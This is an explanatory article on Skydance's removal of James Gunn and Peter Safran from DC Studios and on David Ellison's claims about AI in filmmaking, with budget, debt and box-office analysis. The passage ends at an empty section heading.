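# James Gunn's removal from DC Studios and the reaction to David Ellison's remarks on AI

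## How James Gunn and Peter Safran lost control of DC Studios

DC Studios, a division of the American media company Skydance, makes films and television series about DC Comics characters such as Superman and Batman. The director James Gunn and the producer Peter Safran led it jointly from November 2022. On the morning of 9 November 2026, Skydance announced that the two would give up the post and that Jeremy Latcham, a former Marvel Studios executive, would take over on 1 December. That afternoon David Ellison, Skydance's chairman and chief executive, told investors that AI could become "the biggest creative unlock in modern history". A day later, the GamesRadar+ article *After ousting James Gunn* (2026) mentioned both events in its headline. It is disputed whether the events are connected beyond their timing.

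### DC Studios and its new owner

Warner Bros. Discovery hired Gunn and Safran, a few months after the merger that created the company, to restart its DC characters in a single connected story world, now known as the DCU. They ran DC Studios, which belonged to Warner Bros. Discovery until October 2026, but not Warner Bros. itself. Michael De Luca and Pamela Abdy headed the film division as a whole (mxdwn Movies, *James Gunn And Peter Safran In As Merger Looms*, 2026). *David Ellison's Skydance replaces DC Studios bosses James Gunn and Peter Safran* (McGowan, 2026) gives the two men's backgrounds. Gunn wrote and directed all three *Guardians of the Galaxy* films for Marvel, and his first film for DC was *The Suicide Squad* in 2021. Safran produced that film, several earlier DC adaptations and the *Conjuring* horror series.

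Ellison's company acquired DC through two purchases. It bought Paramount for $8 billion in 2025, then sought to buy Warner Bros. Discovery, which had agreed that December to sell its studio and streaming business to Netflix. Paramount made a hostile bid, an offer made without the consent of the target's management. Netflix withdrew after Paramount raised its offer to $31 a share for the entire company, and Warner signed a merger agreement in late February 2026. The sale closed on Tuesday 6 October at $81 billion, or nearly $111 billion including debt, according to *Paramount completes its takeover of Warner Bros to become one Hollywood giant* (Grantham-Philips, 2026).

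The combined company took the name Skydance. It owns two major film studios along with HBO, CBS and CNN, as Parlevliet (2026), in *Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery Merger Closes*, lists them. Ellison shares the top of it with a new co-chief executive, Ynon Kreiz. (Some outlets call both men co-CEOs, though Ellison is also chairman.)

Latcham, the successor, joined Marvel Studios in 2004, before its connected film series began, and rose to senior vice president of production and development. *Who is Jeremy Latcham?* (Cartwright, 2026) credits him with work on *Iron Man*, *The Avengers* and the first *Guardians of the Galaxy*, which Gunn directed, so the two already knew each other. Latcham left Marvel in 2017 to start his own production company and later made *Dungeons & Dragons: Honor Among Thieves*. The first Associated Press report, which ABC News published as *Gunn and Safran out at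 DC Studios as Skydance appoints Marvel vet* (2026), spells his name "Latchman" throughout, so a search for early coverage may need both spellings.

### The assurance and the visit

Ellison met Gunn and Safran in person on Thursday 1 October, five days before the sale closed. *DC Studios' Gunn and Safran to report directly to David Ellison* (MacDonald, 2026) quotes an account of the meeting from the trade paper *The Hollywood Reporter*, which cited several unnamed sources. According to that account, the meeting went well, and the two left with an invitation to stay and, in one source's words, "keep doing what you're doing".

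Matthew Belloni of the newsletter company Puck was more guarded, writing that the pair would be invited to stay "at least initially" and that Paramount was not confirming this or commenting. The A.V. Club's *James Gunn, Peter Safran are Skydance-proof, at least for now* repeated his report on 2 October and mentioned that Gunn, who seemed optimistic, at least in public, had just reposted Ellison's video about the new company.

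Firmer evidence came on 5 October, when Skydance's executive structure became public. Gunn and Safran would report directly to Ellison and Kreiz, much as they had reported to David Zaslav, the head of Warner Bros. Discovery, while De Luca and Abdy were leaving. The DC logo also appeared beside those of Paramount and Warner Bros. in the graphic introducing the merged company. The trade press called Gunn and Safran safe on the basis of a private conversation, known through anonymous sources, and a place on an organisation chart, but neither committed Skydance to keeping them for any length of time.

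It lasted about five weeks. On Friday 6 November, Ellison and Kreiz went to Gunn and Safran's office on the Warner Bros. lot and told them that the company had decided to go in another direction. McGowan and Mathai (2026), in *James Gunn And Peter Safran's DC Studios Exit Explained*, both take this account from *The Hollywood Reporter*, so it rests on one report. Mathai adds that Gunn had just finished filming *Man of Tomorrow*, his sequel to *Superman*, and was drafting a script for a third Superman film. He and Safran also wanted to develop more horror films on modest budgets like that of *Clayface*, their film from that autumn.

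It is less clear how long Ellison had been planning the change. *DC in Flux Again* (Fuster and Gonzalez, 2026) cites insiders who date the plan to before the merger closed. If they are right, Ellison was already preparing the change around the time he reassured the pair. The French site COMICSBLOG.fr, in *DC Studios* (2026), repeats a claim from *Vulture*, the culture site of *New York* magazine, whose Skydance sources said Ellison habitually assures department heads of his confidence, keeps them on the organization chart until the last moment and then dismisses them without warning. COMICSBLOG.fr thinks he probably did the same here and already had Latcham under a confidential contract.

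All of that comes from anonymous sources, and COMICSBLOG.fr is openly hostile to the Ellisons, but the dates support part of it. Skydance named Latcham, with a title and a starting date, on the Monday after the Friday visit. Recruiting a studio president takes longer than a weekend, so the talks with him must have begun before Gunn and Safran heard anything. The insiders are the only source for whether those talks began before 1 October. If they did, Ellison's assurance was misleading when he gave it. Otherwise, he may have changed his mind later. Few people at the company can have known either way, since *DC Palace Coup* (Frank, 2026) cites company sources who said the news blindsided staff inside Skydance.

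### The announcement and the statements

The news broke on Monday 9 November. Fuster's *James Gunn and Peter Safran Out at DC Studios* (2026) was online at 9:15 a.m. Los Angeles time. The announcement came from Skydance Motion Picture Group, the company's film arm, with statements from nearly everyone involved. Cartwright cites a press release, while Bam Smack Pow's *James Gunn releases a statement after stepping down from the DC Studios* (2026), which prints the fullest text of the statements, places them in Skydance's third-quarter earnings report.

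Ellison and Kreiz praised Gunn and Safran for "resetting the foundation and building a slate we're incredibly proud of" (a slate is the films and series a studio has planned or in production). They thanked the pair for their commitment, called Latcham a longtime creative partner of both, and said they were confident the transition would be smooth. They gave no reason for the change. The closest they came was a vague promise of "doubling down on our commitment to fans".

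Gunn and Safran's joint statement was just as cordial. They recalled setting out four years earlier to unite DC under one creative vision, and said they were proud to have restored Superman to the centre of it and eager to see what Latcham would bring. They also said they were "excited to return to what drew us to this job in the first place", which was telling stories.

Gunn then posted a longer, more personal statement on Instagram. GamesRadar+'s *James Gunn is "incredibly relieved" amid surprise DC Studios shake-up* quotes much of it. He called *Man of Tomorrow* the best filmmaking experience of his life. He also wrote that he "disliked the at-times corporate nature of the job" and found it hardest to divide his time between projects he loved, projects he cared about less and a studio head's other duties. He said he would miss the people and helping look after the characters, but was "incredibly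 relieved and excited to get back to pure filmmaking".

According to the same post, he was not leaving DC altogether. *Man of Tomorrow* was still to come, and he had "just been engaged" to write another DC project, which he did not name. After that, he wrote, "we'll see where it goes".

That afternoon, Skydance held its earnings call, where executives present the quarter's results and take questions from financial analysts. Ellison thanked Gunn and Safran, welcomed Latcham and, according to Frank, spoke of an "aligned shared vision and optimism" about what the company could do with its stories. He also made his remarks on AI during the call. The call may help explain the timing of the announcement, since companies have an ordinary reason to announce a change of management before facing analysts. This is an inference from the order of events, and Skydance has not given it as a reason.

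On 10 November, GamesRadar+ published the article that discussed Gunn's removal together with the reaction to Ellison's remarks on AI. The site had already covered Gunn's departure under a headline about his relief, without mentioning AI.

### Stepped down, ousted or fired

Coverage that week described Gunn and Safran's departure in at least three ways. The official announcement said they were "stepping down". The Associated Press used the same phrase in its opening lines, but later in the report said that the pair were not surviving the merger. Within hours, Walsh (2026), in *SHOCKER*, put the phrase in quotation marks and pointed out that it was unknown whether the two had left voluntarily or Skydance was letting them step down to avoid firing them.

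Some facts fit the gentler wording. Gunn and Safran signed a friendly statement, the changeover was three weeks away, both men are still producing DC films, and Gunn had a new assignment. His relief is also believable because the complaints behind it are so specific. But he could be relieved about a decision someone else made, and in the passages GamesRadar+ quotes, he does not write that leaving was his idea.

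Frank prefers "ousted", GamesRadar+ uses "ousting" in its headline of 10 November, and Fuster and Gonzalez write of an "ouster". The visit of 6 November supports this wording. If *The Hollywood Reporter* is right, Ellison and Kreiz made the decision and then informed Gunn and Safran. The plans that Mathai describes also support it. Gunn could have written a third Superman film as a director for hire, but he and Safran were also still lining up a run of inexpensive horror films, which is a studio head's work.

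Strange (2026) puts it most bluntly in *AI Slop War*, writing that Ellison fired Gunn and the company framed it as Gunn stepping down. The web page title of Fuster and Gonzalez's article also uses "fired". The word is roughly accurate for the executive post, since by the available account the employer ended the arrangement. But it could wrongly suggest that Skydance wanted nothing more to do with Gunn and Safran, when the studio left Gunn in charge of its next Superman film and hired him to write another script.

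The terms of the exit could still change this assessment slightly. Frank reports that Skydance declined to comment beyond its statement, so the two sides may have spent the three days between the visit and the announcement negotiating a departure that both could present as voluntary. McGowan, writing two days after the announcement, says that Skydance "removed" the pair. That seems the safest wording, because it attributes the decision to the company, which the evidence supports, without making a claim about the contracts.

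### Latcham's place in the company

The top job at DC Studios became less senior when Latcham replaced Gunn and Safran. They were co-chairmen and co-chief executives and reported directly to the head of the parent company. Latcham is president and chief creative officer, not "sole CEO" as Walsh's early report said. He reports to Dana Goldberg and Josh Greenstein, the co-chairs of Skydance Motion Picture Group, who came from the Paramount side of the merger and were expected to replace De Luca and Abdy. MacDonald (2026), in *Monday shocker*, noted the demotion the day it happened, writing that Latcham had "already slipped down the org chart".

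Latcham oversees DC's films, television and animation, as Gunn and Safran did, but he lacks their independence from the people who run the film group. Under the October chart, Gunn and Safran could take a plan straight to Ellison and Kreiz. Latcham has two executives in between, Goldberg and Greenstein, who also supervise his television series even though they run a film division. Their statement suggests that they will take an interest in DC's work. They promised that under Latcham every DC film and show would pass "through the prism of the legions of fans who love and champion it".

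Latcham officially took up the post on schedule on Tuesday 1 December, COMICSBLOG.fr reported that day. *Man of Tomorrow*, which Gunn was still finishing when Skydance announced the change, is due for release on 9 July 2027. According to COMICSBLOG.fr, the decisions facing Latcham include a second season of the series *Lanterns*, the next Batman film, and whether to keep the DCU that Gunn and Safran built or start again.

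## What David Ellison said AI would do for filmmaking

On the earnings call of 9 November, David Ellison argued that AI would make films cheaper to produce and that studios could then afford to take more chances. He also said that artists would remain essential. Strange quotes his remarks at the greatest length. The remarks contain at least six claims, some much better supported than others.

### The claims on the call

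Ellison was talking about production when he used the phrase that made headlines, "the biggest creative unlock in modern history". He compared AI with the arrival in the early 1990s of computer-generated imagery (CGI) and digital compositing, which joins separately made images into a single shot. He credited those techniques with *Jurassic Park* and *Terminator 2*, and found it hard to imagine that AI would matter less.

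Nobody can check this forecast yet, but there is a decent argument for it. CGI mainly changed the shots that needed effects. AI software can also help people plan a shoot, translate dialogue, write code and sell the finished film, so modest gains at each stage could add up to more than CGI achieved. Ellison also predicted that every department in the company would use the tools and become more productive. Effects professionals have had reservations, however. In VFX Voice, a visual effects magazine, a developer named Salvini says artists are commonly frustrated that when a generated image is nearly right, they struggle to change only the part that is wrong.

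On the call, Ellison promised that AI is a tool for artists and "will never be a replacement". When he took over Paramount in 2025, he made the same promise about technology in general, calling it a "multiplier" for human creativity.

He also said that "truly handcrafted storytelling" would always command a premium in a world of AI slop, a disparaging name for cheap, low-quality material made with generative AI (software that produces images, video, sound or text from instructions and examples). As evidence, he cited the summer box office and growing engagement on the streaming service Paramount+. In its letter to shareholders that day, Skydance (2026) reported that *Heart of the Beast*, an original film by David Ayer, had taken more than $180 million worldwide, and that revenue at Paramount+ had grown 21% in a year. People are evidently still paying for conventional films and series, but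 Ellison did not compare handcrafted work with AI-made work, which he would need to do to show that people pay extra for it.

The claim about franchise IP, meaning characters and stories a company owns and can reuse, has a clearer economic logic. If anyone can generate a passable spaceship or superhero, the scarce thing is a character that audiences already love and only one company may legally use. Fortune (2025) reported a similar argument from Grous, an analyst at the investment firm ARK Invest, while Netflix and Paramount were bidding for Warner Bros. Grous thought the price was approaching $100 billion because of the library and the chance to license it to an AI company, as Disney had just done with OpenAI. He also warned that an owner could take something like Harry Potter and "just create slop around it". Both the opportunity and the risk are large for Skydance, which counts about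 forty franchises that have each brought in at least $1 billion over the past 15 years.

Ellison also said that AI would make the budgets of original films "more digestible" and therefore the risk easier to accept. Reporters had asked him in October how he would balance originality against the company's debt. According to *Skydance boss David Ellison promises company will still take 'original' risks*, he said the company would "absolutely" tell original stories and named the vampire film *Sinners* as his favourite of 2025. A company releasing thirty films a year can make both originals and sequels, but if AI also raises the value of famous characters, executives have a reason to spend any savings on more films about those characters.

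### The *Terminator* example

Ellison's most specific evidence was *The Terminator*, which he calls one of his favourite films. He told investors that James Cameron made it in 1983 for $4 million and that a shot-for-shot remake would now cost $60 million to $70 million. Few studios would risk that much on a first-time filmmaker with an original idea and a lead actor, Arnold Schwarzenegger, who was not yet one of the biggest stars in the world. More studios might take that risk if AI lowered the cost.

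Some of the details are imprecise. Film reference works usually put the budget at about $6.4 million, and Cameron shot the film in 1984. It was his second directing credit, after *Piranha II*, and Schwarzenegger had already had a hit with *Conan the Barbarian*. The point about risk mostly holds despite these corrections, but the budget affects the arithmetic.

By Ellison's figures, making the film today would cost 15 to 17.5 times what it did in 1984. Much of that increase is inflation. US consumer prices have risen a little more than threefold since then, so his $4 million is worth about $13 million today, and the documented $6.4 million slightly over $20 million. After adjusting for inflation, a $60 million to $70 million remake would cost about five times the original budget he gave, or about three times the documented one.

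That is still a large gap, if his estimate of the modern price is sound, and he did not explain it. It might come from crew wages that have risen faster than prices, longer schedules, better-paid actors or studio overheads, and AI would close it only by making those things cheaper. Effects are an unlikely cause in a shot-for-shot remake. Cameron used puppets, models, make-up and the streets of Los Angeles at night, and a modern effects company could match much of that without generative AI.

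*Ex Machina* complicates Ellison's argument. It was Alex Garland's first film as director, his script was original, and his story, like Cameron's, was about a dangerous machine in human form. It cost about $15 million in 2014, or roughly $21 million today, almost exactly the inflation-adjusted budget of *The Terminator*, and it won the Academy Award for visual effects. So a new director could make an ambitious science fiction film on that scale well before the current AI tools existed. Ellison could fairly answer that such films are rare, and that he was talking about how seldom studios take that risk.

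Ellison's own record with the series also complicates the example. Fortune (2026) counts the *Terminator* reboot among Skydance's disappointments. In a *New York Times* opinion piece quoted by Hiru News, Ellison conceded that *Terminator: Dark Fate* fell short financially, and argued that a studio should take more "shots on goal" because nobody can guarantee a hit. This is perhaps the best argument for cheaper production. If executives cannot predict which films will succeed, they do better to make many affordable films than a few expensive ones.

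### How far cheaper effects lower a budget

Strange took Ellison to mean that Skydance would use AI to make CGI and special effects cheaper, not to replace actors and artists. On that reading, the proportion of a film's budget saved is the share spent on effects multiplied by the proportion by which AI reduces their cost.

The figures below illustrate a hypothetical film with a budget of $65 million, the midpoint of the range Ellison gave for a modern *Terminator*.

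| Effects share of the budget | Budget if effects cost half as much | Budget if effects cost nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $61.75 million | $58.5 million |
| 20% | $58.5 million | $52 million |
| 40% | $52 million | $39 million |

If effects make up a fifth of the budget, halving their cost saves 10% of the total. Even if effects took the highest share of the budget and became free, the film would still cost $39 million, nearly twice the inflation-adjusted cost of the original. Cutting the budget from $65 million to $20 million, or almost 70%, would also require cuts to the cast, crew, sets and shooting schedule.

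A studio also has to advertise the film. If it spends another $40 million on marketing, for a total of $105 million, the 10% saving on production is only about 6% of the money at risk.

A small saving can still decide whether a film gets made. If executives expect a film to earn the studio $100 million, they turn it down at a total cost of $105 million and approve it at $98.5 million. Ellison's mechanism works for films this close to breaking even, and a large studio probably has quite a few of them. But films with the most effects save the most. On a $200 million superhero film with 40% of its budget in effects, halving the effects bill saves $40 million, more than six times the saving on the $65 million film in the 20% row. Cheaper effects alone would therefore help large franchise films most. Ellison has not said how he would direct the money towards originals.

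The history of CGI is another reason for caution. *Terminator 2*, one of Ellison's two examples from the 1990s, cost around $100 million, about fifteen times as much as the first film. Cameron used the new techniques to attempt more, and studios did the same for decades. Filmmakers may likewise spend what AI saves on more elaborate films, which would support his claim about creativity but weaken his claim about budgets.

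### Making a film 15 or 20 times

Ellison had described a more radical use of AI in March 2026, at a finance conference where he spoke with Gerry Cardinale, who invests in his company and sits on its board. *David Ellison's AI Plan* (Barmack, 2026) quotes him as saying that if "you can make the movie 15 times, 20 times" and get audience feedback, you will tell better stories. Studios already show unfinished films to test audiences and sometimes reshoot scenes afterwards. Ellison's idea was to make many versions and learn quickly which worked.

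The plan makes sense only if most of the twenty versions are rough drafts, perhaps with generated images standing in for scenes that haven't been shot. If each draft cost 1% of a $65 million budget (again an illustration), twenty would cost $13 million. That is twice what the film would save if AI halved an effects bill that made up a fifth of the budget. The studio would be paying for information that might help it avoid a flop.

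It is unclear how good that information would be. Test scores vary by chance, and the more versions a studio tests, the more luck is likely to inflate the top score. If twenty versions were equally good and chance varied their average scores with a standard deviation of about 3 points out of 100, the top score would on average be 5 to 6 points too high. The studio could correct for this by showing the winning version to a new audience, but it would still learn only what test audiences like. A film as strange as some of the originals Ellison admires might score badly in every version.

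The plan is also in tension with his praise of handcrafted work. A director might welcome twenty quick sketches to explore a story, but would probably object if executives chose the ending from a table of scores. Barmack calls choosing by score "AI-as-tastemaker" and expects every union and director to oppose it. Ellison has not said who would choose the ending.

In the shareholder letter, Skydance said it was applying Paramount's methods to Warner's films, including "testing earlier" and using real-time market data. This fits the March idea, but a cautious studio might do the same with ordinary test screenings. Skydance did not mention AI or multiple versions in that passage.

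### The debt and the back office

Barmack thinks the change will begin somewhere "far less cinematic", which his headline identifies as the back office, meaning administration and other work that audiences never see. Skydance owed about $80 billion by his October figure, and any tool that frees cash is attractive to a company with that much debt. It is also practical to start there, because a company can automate invoices without persuading a director, and a mistake in an invoice does not ruin a film.

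The November results gave a higher debt figure, which EconoTimes' *Skydance Reports $87 Billion in Gross Debt After Warner Acquisition* (2026) describes as gross debt, meaning debt before subtracting the company's cash. The lower October number may subtract the cash or may be an earlier estimate. Skydance wants to reduce its debt, net of cash, to three times its annual adjusted earnings by the end of 2029, and expects more cash to go out than to come in during 2026. Its shares fell 8.7% the day after the call, but it had also warned of weak results from Warner's autumn films, so the fall does not show what investors thought about AI.

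To help pay the debt down, Skydance aims to save at least $6 billion a year within three years. Lang (2026), in *Skydance Bets On AI To Help Reduce Its $87 Billion Debt Burden*, gives the breakdown:

- $2.2 billion from corporate operations, through merged departments, fewer overlapping jobs, less office space and AI for administrative work
- $1.4 billion from technology, through shared streaming and computer systems, merged teams and AI coding tools
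- $1 billion from marketing
- $1.4 billion from outside contractors and suppliers

AI appears in the plans for the first two areas, which together make up $3.6 billion. The AI savings in those areas cannot exceed that sum and are probably far lower, since most of the measures are what any two large companies do after a merger. Skydance has not said how much it expects AI to contribute.

Ellison indicated that the forecasts do not yet include any savings from AI in film production, which is good evidence for Barmack's view. The company has promised investors savings from offices and computer systems, while Ellison, its chief executive, talks about AI in filmmaking as a possible source of further savings. Some doubt remains because studios usually hire outside companies to make their visual effects, and Skydance has not said whether its planned savings from suppliers include those companies.

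Ellison's company was promoting AI to investors in these terms well before the Warner purchase. The Ankler's *Why Did WBD Mention AI 8 Times in One Call?* describes a presentation to Wall Street after his provisional deal for Paramount in 2024, which promised that AI tools would "enhance creativity while driving production efficiencies". The article also found that entertainment executives mostly talk to investors about AI as a way to save money.

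### The AI that Skydance is known to use

The best-documented uses are in software and data. *Paramount Leaders Praise AI for Finishing Hours of Work in Minutes* (2026) describes a quarterly technology meeting at Paramount in June, based on a screenshot that *Business Insider* obtained. Managers in the streaming business reported that an AI tool for sorting data problems had finished a two- to four-hour task in under ten minutes. Staff had also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to do a job in minutes that once took days. Paramount chose these successes itself, so they are weak evidence of the average gain, but they do confirm that the company was using AI in its offices before the merger.

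There is less evidence about filmmaking. Skydance made part of *Spellbound*, an animated film released on Netflix in 2024, on a "studio in the cloud" that it built with Oracle, the software company Ellison's father co-founded. In a July 2024 Reuters report carried by Business Recorder, Ellison said the system increased efficiency and reduced costs. He planned to extend it to all the company's animation. The system he described let animators work on remote computers instead of machines in their own building, which does not by itself make the film an AI production. Screen Daily reported the cloud studio alongside his plans for AI tools, which it said the company "will use".

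Ellison's other examples are still ideas. In August 2025, according to TheWrap's *New Paramount Speaks*, he said the industry was perhaps three years from letting his daughter talk for 20 minutes with a dog from the children's series *PAW Patrol*. On the November call he mentioned using the tools to personalise sign-ups, search and recommendations on the streaming services. He also said Skydance had been developing AI tools whose early results suggested that "content will be easier to produce", but he doesn't name a tool or a film in the published extracts.

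Some of Skydance's competitors have been more specific about how they will use AI. IBC reports that Lionsgate has bought a stake in the generative AI company Runway and uses its software for storyboards, shot planning and finished images. The two companies will also develop a short series based on Lionsgate's existing stories. According to TechRepublic's *AI Goes Hollywood*, A24 signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind in 2026 under which filmmakers and researchers will work side by side. The same article calls Disney's partnership with OpenAI "short-lived".

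Skydance does not appear to have announced a comparable partner for filmmaking, or any film made with generative AI. It names no AI tool when describing its film studios in the shareholder letter. GamesRadar+ also found it unclear how far upcoming projects would use AI, "if at all".

### Whether AI can save money without replacing artists

Lang asks what will happen to the people who now do the work if studios can make the same films faster and cheaper, as Ellison promises. Artists' wages make up most of an effects bill, so when AI halves the bill, the studio is usually paying for fewer hours of work, even if every remaining artist uses the software as a tool.

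Ellison has pledged to release 30 films a year, but he said on a call in May that the two studios were already making 30 between them (Star-Telegram, *Paramount's Ellison underscores his pledge to make 30 films a year*), so the pledge keeps output level. If AI cut artists' hours on each film by 20%, Skydance would need to make 37 or 38 films a year to offer them the same amount of work. At 30 films, they would have a fifth less work unless directors used the spare hours to attempt more.

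The best defence of Ellison begins with Skydance's forecasts, which don't count AI savings from film production towards its $6 billion target. The company can therefore meet that target without using AI to replace any artists. It could also put whatever it saves on one film into another. In October it was planning more than 30 films and $40 billion of spending on content, according to the headline figures in *Over 30 Movies, a $40 Billion Content Spend and So Much Debt* (Cheng, Taylor and colleagues, 2026). Ellison said then that he would outspend both Disney and Netflix. If he keeps to that, cheaper films should mean more films or better ones, and the money will still pay people to make them.

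AI can also create work that nobody would have paid for before. Hogg (2026), in *Unearthing Notable Nuggets of the AI Gold Rush*, mentions a tool that the colourist Seth Ricart and the cinematographer Zak Mulligan developed for rotoscoping, the slow job of tracing a figure frame by frame so that artists can treat it separately from the background. The tool makes this affordable for characters throughout a film, which gives a colourist new choices in every scene. The effects company Wētā FX has similar hopes for the AI tools it is building with Amazon, which Cartoon Brew says are meant to take over "mechanical tasks", though people, often beginners, now do those tasks for a living.

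The making of *Jurassic Park* supports both sides of the argument. Steven Spielberg had hired Phil Tippett to animate the dinosaurs with models. After seeing the first computer-generated tests, Tippett remarked that he was extinct, and Spielberg put a version of the line in the film. Tippett stayed on to supervise how the digital dinosaurs moved, and shared an Academy Award for the result. Computers replaced most of the model work but not Tippett's knowledge of animals, and not everyone who did the model work could become a supervisor.

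Ellison's promise is believable if it means that people will go on writing, directing and designing Skydance's films. It does not guarantee how many people will have those jobs. Because the promise is to artists in general, a studio could keep it while cutting half the roles in an effects department. The Hollywood unions have asked for a firmer commitment. McKinsey's *How AI could reinvent film and TV production* summarises their position that generative AI should augment roles and not replace them.

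In a letter to Representative Laura Friedman and Senator Adam Schiff of California, Ellison (2026) wrote that his commitments on cinema releases would "help preserve good jobs and expand opportunities for workers". In October, however, the company's leaders warned staff of "difficult decisions" (Manfredi, 2026), and by the week of the earnings call Skydance had offered buyouts and confirmed layoffs. Merging two companies with overlapping departments would lead to cuts even without AI, so the cuts do not show that Ellison has broken his word to artists. Skydance has not said how much of its planned $6 billion in savings will come from labour, so outsiders cannot yet tell how many of the lost jobs will be creative ones.

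## The case that Gunn was removed over results and direction

Skydance has given no reason for removing Gunn and Safran, so the explanations come from the trade press, which relies mostly on unnamed sources. *The Hollywood Reporter* published the most detailed account late on the day of the announcement, and other sites summarised it. Wilding (2026), in *Why James Gunn Was Fired From DC Studios*, highlights the poor box office of *Supergirl*, the DC film released in June 2026, and clashes with Skydance executives. Sanford (2026), in *More Details Emerge on James Gunn’s Firing as Head of the DCU*, adds that people at Skydance disliked how much power the pair had and how slowly they revealed their plans.

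Roberts (2026) writes in *James Gunn And Peter Safran's DC Studios Exit Was Driven In Part* that IndieWire then reported the removal was partly about saving money. On the afternoon of the announcement, before any of these accounts appeared, Scott (2026) had guessed in *5 Possible Reasons Behind James Gunn And Peter Safran's DC Studios Exit* that the pair were removed for neglecting DC's most famous characters.

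| Reason | Who reported it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| *Supergirl*'s poor ticket sales | *The Hollywood Reporter*, through Wilding; IndieWire, through Roberts | Nobody named in Wilding's introduction or Roberts's summary |
| Clashes with Skydance executives | *The Hollywood Reporter*, through Wilding | Nobody named in Wilding's introduction |
| Gunn and Safran had too much power | *The Hollywood Reporter*, through Sanford | Unnamed people at Skydance |
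| They were slow to reveal their plans | *The Hollywood Reporter*, through Sanford | Unnamed people at Skydance |
| Cost-cutting, after heavy losses at Warner's film unit | IndieWire, through Roberts | An unnamed insider, for the size of the losses |
| Too little use of famous characters | Scott | None, since Scott was speculating |

All of these could be true at once. A flop is a reason to doubt someone's judgement, but a complaint about Gunn and Safran's power would have applied even after a run of hits.

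### Power and plans

The complaint about power is the one best supported by evidence beyond the anonymous accounts. TheWrap's *Where Does DC Go After ‘Supergirl’ Box Office Crash?* quotes Safran telling reporters in 2023 that all of DC's films, television, animation and games now came under "one creative vision, that of James and myself". David Zaslav had granted them that freedom, and Ellison inherited the arrangement. If Ellison had objected only to *Supergirl*, he could have hired Latcham on the same terms instead of making the job more junior.

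The complaint about slowness is at least understandable. In 2023 Gunn and Safran announced ten projects to launch the DCU. One of them, the Batman film *The Brave and the Bold*, still had no production date by the summer of 2026, according to TheWrap. They also stopped *Sgt. Rock*, which Luca Guadagnino was going to direct, shortly before filming because of script problems. Frank notes that they produced far less television than they had promised.

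Part of the delay came from Gunn's policy of not shooting any film until its screenplay was finished. He warned in 2023 that the plan would shift as a result. He had seen other studios spend hundreds of millions of dollars on films whose scripts were two-thirds done, and he blamed the practice for a decline in quality. But a schedule that depends on when writers finish is awkward for a company that has promised 30 films a year and has to give cinemas release dates well in advance.

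### The choice of characters

The argument about direction mostly concerns the characters Gunn and Safran chose. Sanford contrasts them with Kevin Feige, the head of Marvel Studios, who began with *Iron Man*, gave each of his main heroes a film and brought them together in *The Avengers* within four years. Gunn began with Superman but followed him with Supergirl and Clayface, a Batman villain made of living clay. Sanford guesses that Ellison thought they were passing up too much money, and Latcham's years at Marvel are consistent with that.

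Some people in the industry had said much the same in June. An unnamed DC insider told TheWrap that announcing a universe had been "dumb" because it created an expectation that a single Superman film could not meet. A studio insider said that nobody can launch a hero below the top tier on such a large budget any more.

*Clayface* did well with a more obscure character than Supergirl, and it cost less than a quarter as much as *Supergirl*. The problem with *Supergirl* may therefore have been its budget more than its heroine. Gunn and Safran planned to make more cheap horror films, which suggests that they had reached the same conclusion. They may have agreed with their critics about budgets more than the talk of clashes suggests.

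*Supergirl* also had problems that a more famous character would not have fixed. Coyle (2026), in *Big-budget ‘Supergirl’ is among DC Studios’ worst flops for an opening weekend*, mentions reports that the film was heavily cut after test screenings. Reviews were poor, and opening-weekend audiences gave the film a B- in CinemaScore exit polls. The studio had hoped to attract young women, but 59% of those audiences were male and 65% were over 25.

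### What the three films earned

Cinemas keep a share of ticket sales, and the split with the studio varies by country and contract. Hollywood studios usually keep somewhat more than half in North America and less abroad, so analysts often assume half overall. Fortune (2026) puts Universal's share of ticket sales from the last three *Jurassic World* films at $1.6 billion, about half of the roughly $3.2 billion the films grossed.

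The table below applies that assumption to the three DC films. Frank gives ticket sales for all three, though those for *Clayface* cover only its first two weeks. Frank also gives the budget of *Clayface*, and the other two budgets come from The Numbers' *Superman (2025)* and *Supergirl (2026)*. JoBlo's *Did James Gunn’s Superman make a profit at the box office?* puts marketing for *Superman* at $125 million, and Gizmodo repeats an estimate of $120 million for *Supergirl* from the trade paper *Variety*. The marketing figure for *Clayface* is assumed to equal its production budget.

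| Millions of dollars | *Superman* | *Supergirl* | *Clayface* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide ticket sales | 618 | 126 | 109 |
| Studio's half | 309 | 63 | 54.5 |
| Production budget | 225 | 170 | 40 |
| Position before marketing | +84 | −107 | +14.5 |
| Marketing | 125 | 120 | 40 (assumed) |
| Position after marketing | −41 | −227 | −25.5 |

The result depends little on the exact split. If the studio kept 55% of North American sales and 40% of the rest, the estimate for *Superman* would fall by about $9 million and the one for *Supergirl* by less than $2 million. *Supergirl*'s budget is less certain. SlashFilm's *How Supergirl's Box Office Failure Could Reshape The Future* repeats the trade site Deadline's figure of $186 million, and using that figure would add $16 million to the loss.

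On these numbers, all three films lost money in cinemas. But a studio also earns from discs, digital sales, streaming and merchandise, and the trade press usually counts some of that income when it estimates the ticket sales a film needs to break even. *Variety* put that figure at about $300 million for *Supergirl*. The studio's half would be $150 million, against costs of $290 million, so *Variety* must have counted about $140 million from other sources.

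*Variety* also predicted a loss of almost $100 million, assuming *Supergirl* would gross about $200 million. The film fell about $74 million short, which cost the studio another $37 million in ticket income. The loss is therefore roughly $135 million, or more if weak ticket sales also reduced the film's earnings from home viewing. The prediction in TheWrap's *‘Supergirl’ to Lose $85 Million After Box Office Blunder*, published days after the opening, now looks too low.

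*Superman* is harder to judge. *Here's How Much Of A Profit SUPERMAN Has Reportedly Earned* repeats *Variety*'s estimate of around $125 million in theatrical profit, which Warner had not confirmed. SlashFilm's *Superman's Box Office Profits Are Reportedly Triple Man Of Steel's* accepts the figure because the film needed about $500 million to break even and took $614 million. But the studio keeps only half of each dollar above the break-even point, so the final excess of $118 million is worth $59 million to it. *Variety*'s figure could still be right if the marketing cost less than reported or home sales were strong. A profit between $60 million and $125 million seems reasonable.

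*Clayface* will probably make a profit. Under the assumptions in the table, it would have to sell $160 million in tickets to cover its costs from cinemas alone, and it had sold $109 million with part of its run still to come. Even if it sold no more, $25.5 million from discs, streaming and television would cover the rest of its costs.

Together, the films produced somewhere between a small profit and a loss of several tens of millions of dollars. That is a disappointing return on $435 million of production spending, but not a disaster, and one film caused nearly all the losses.

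### The argument from cost

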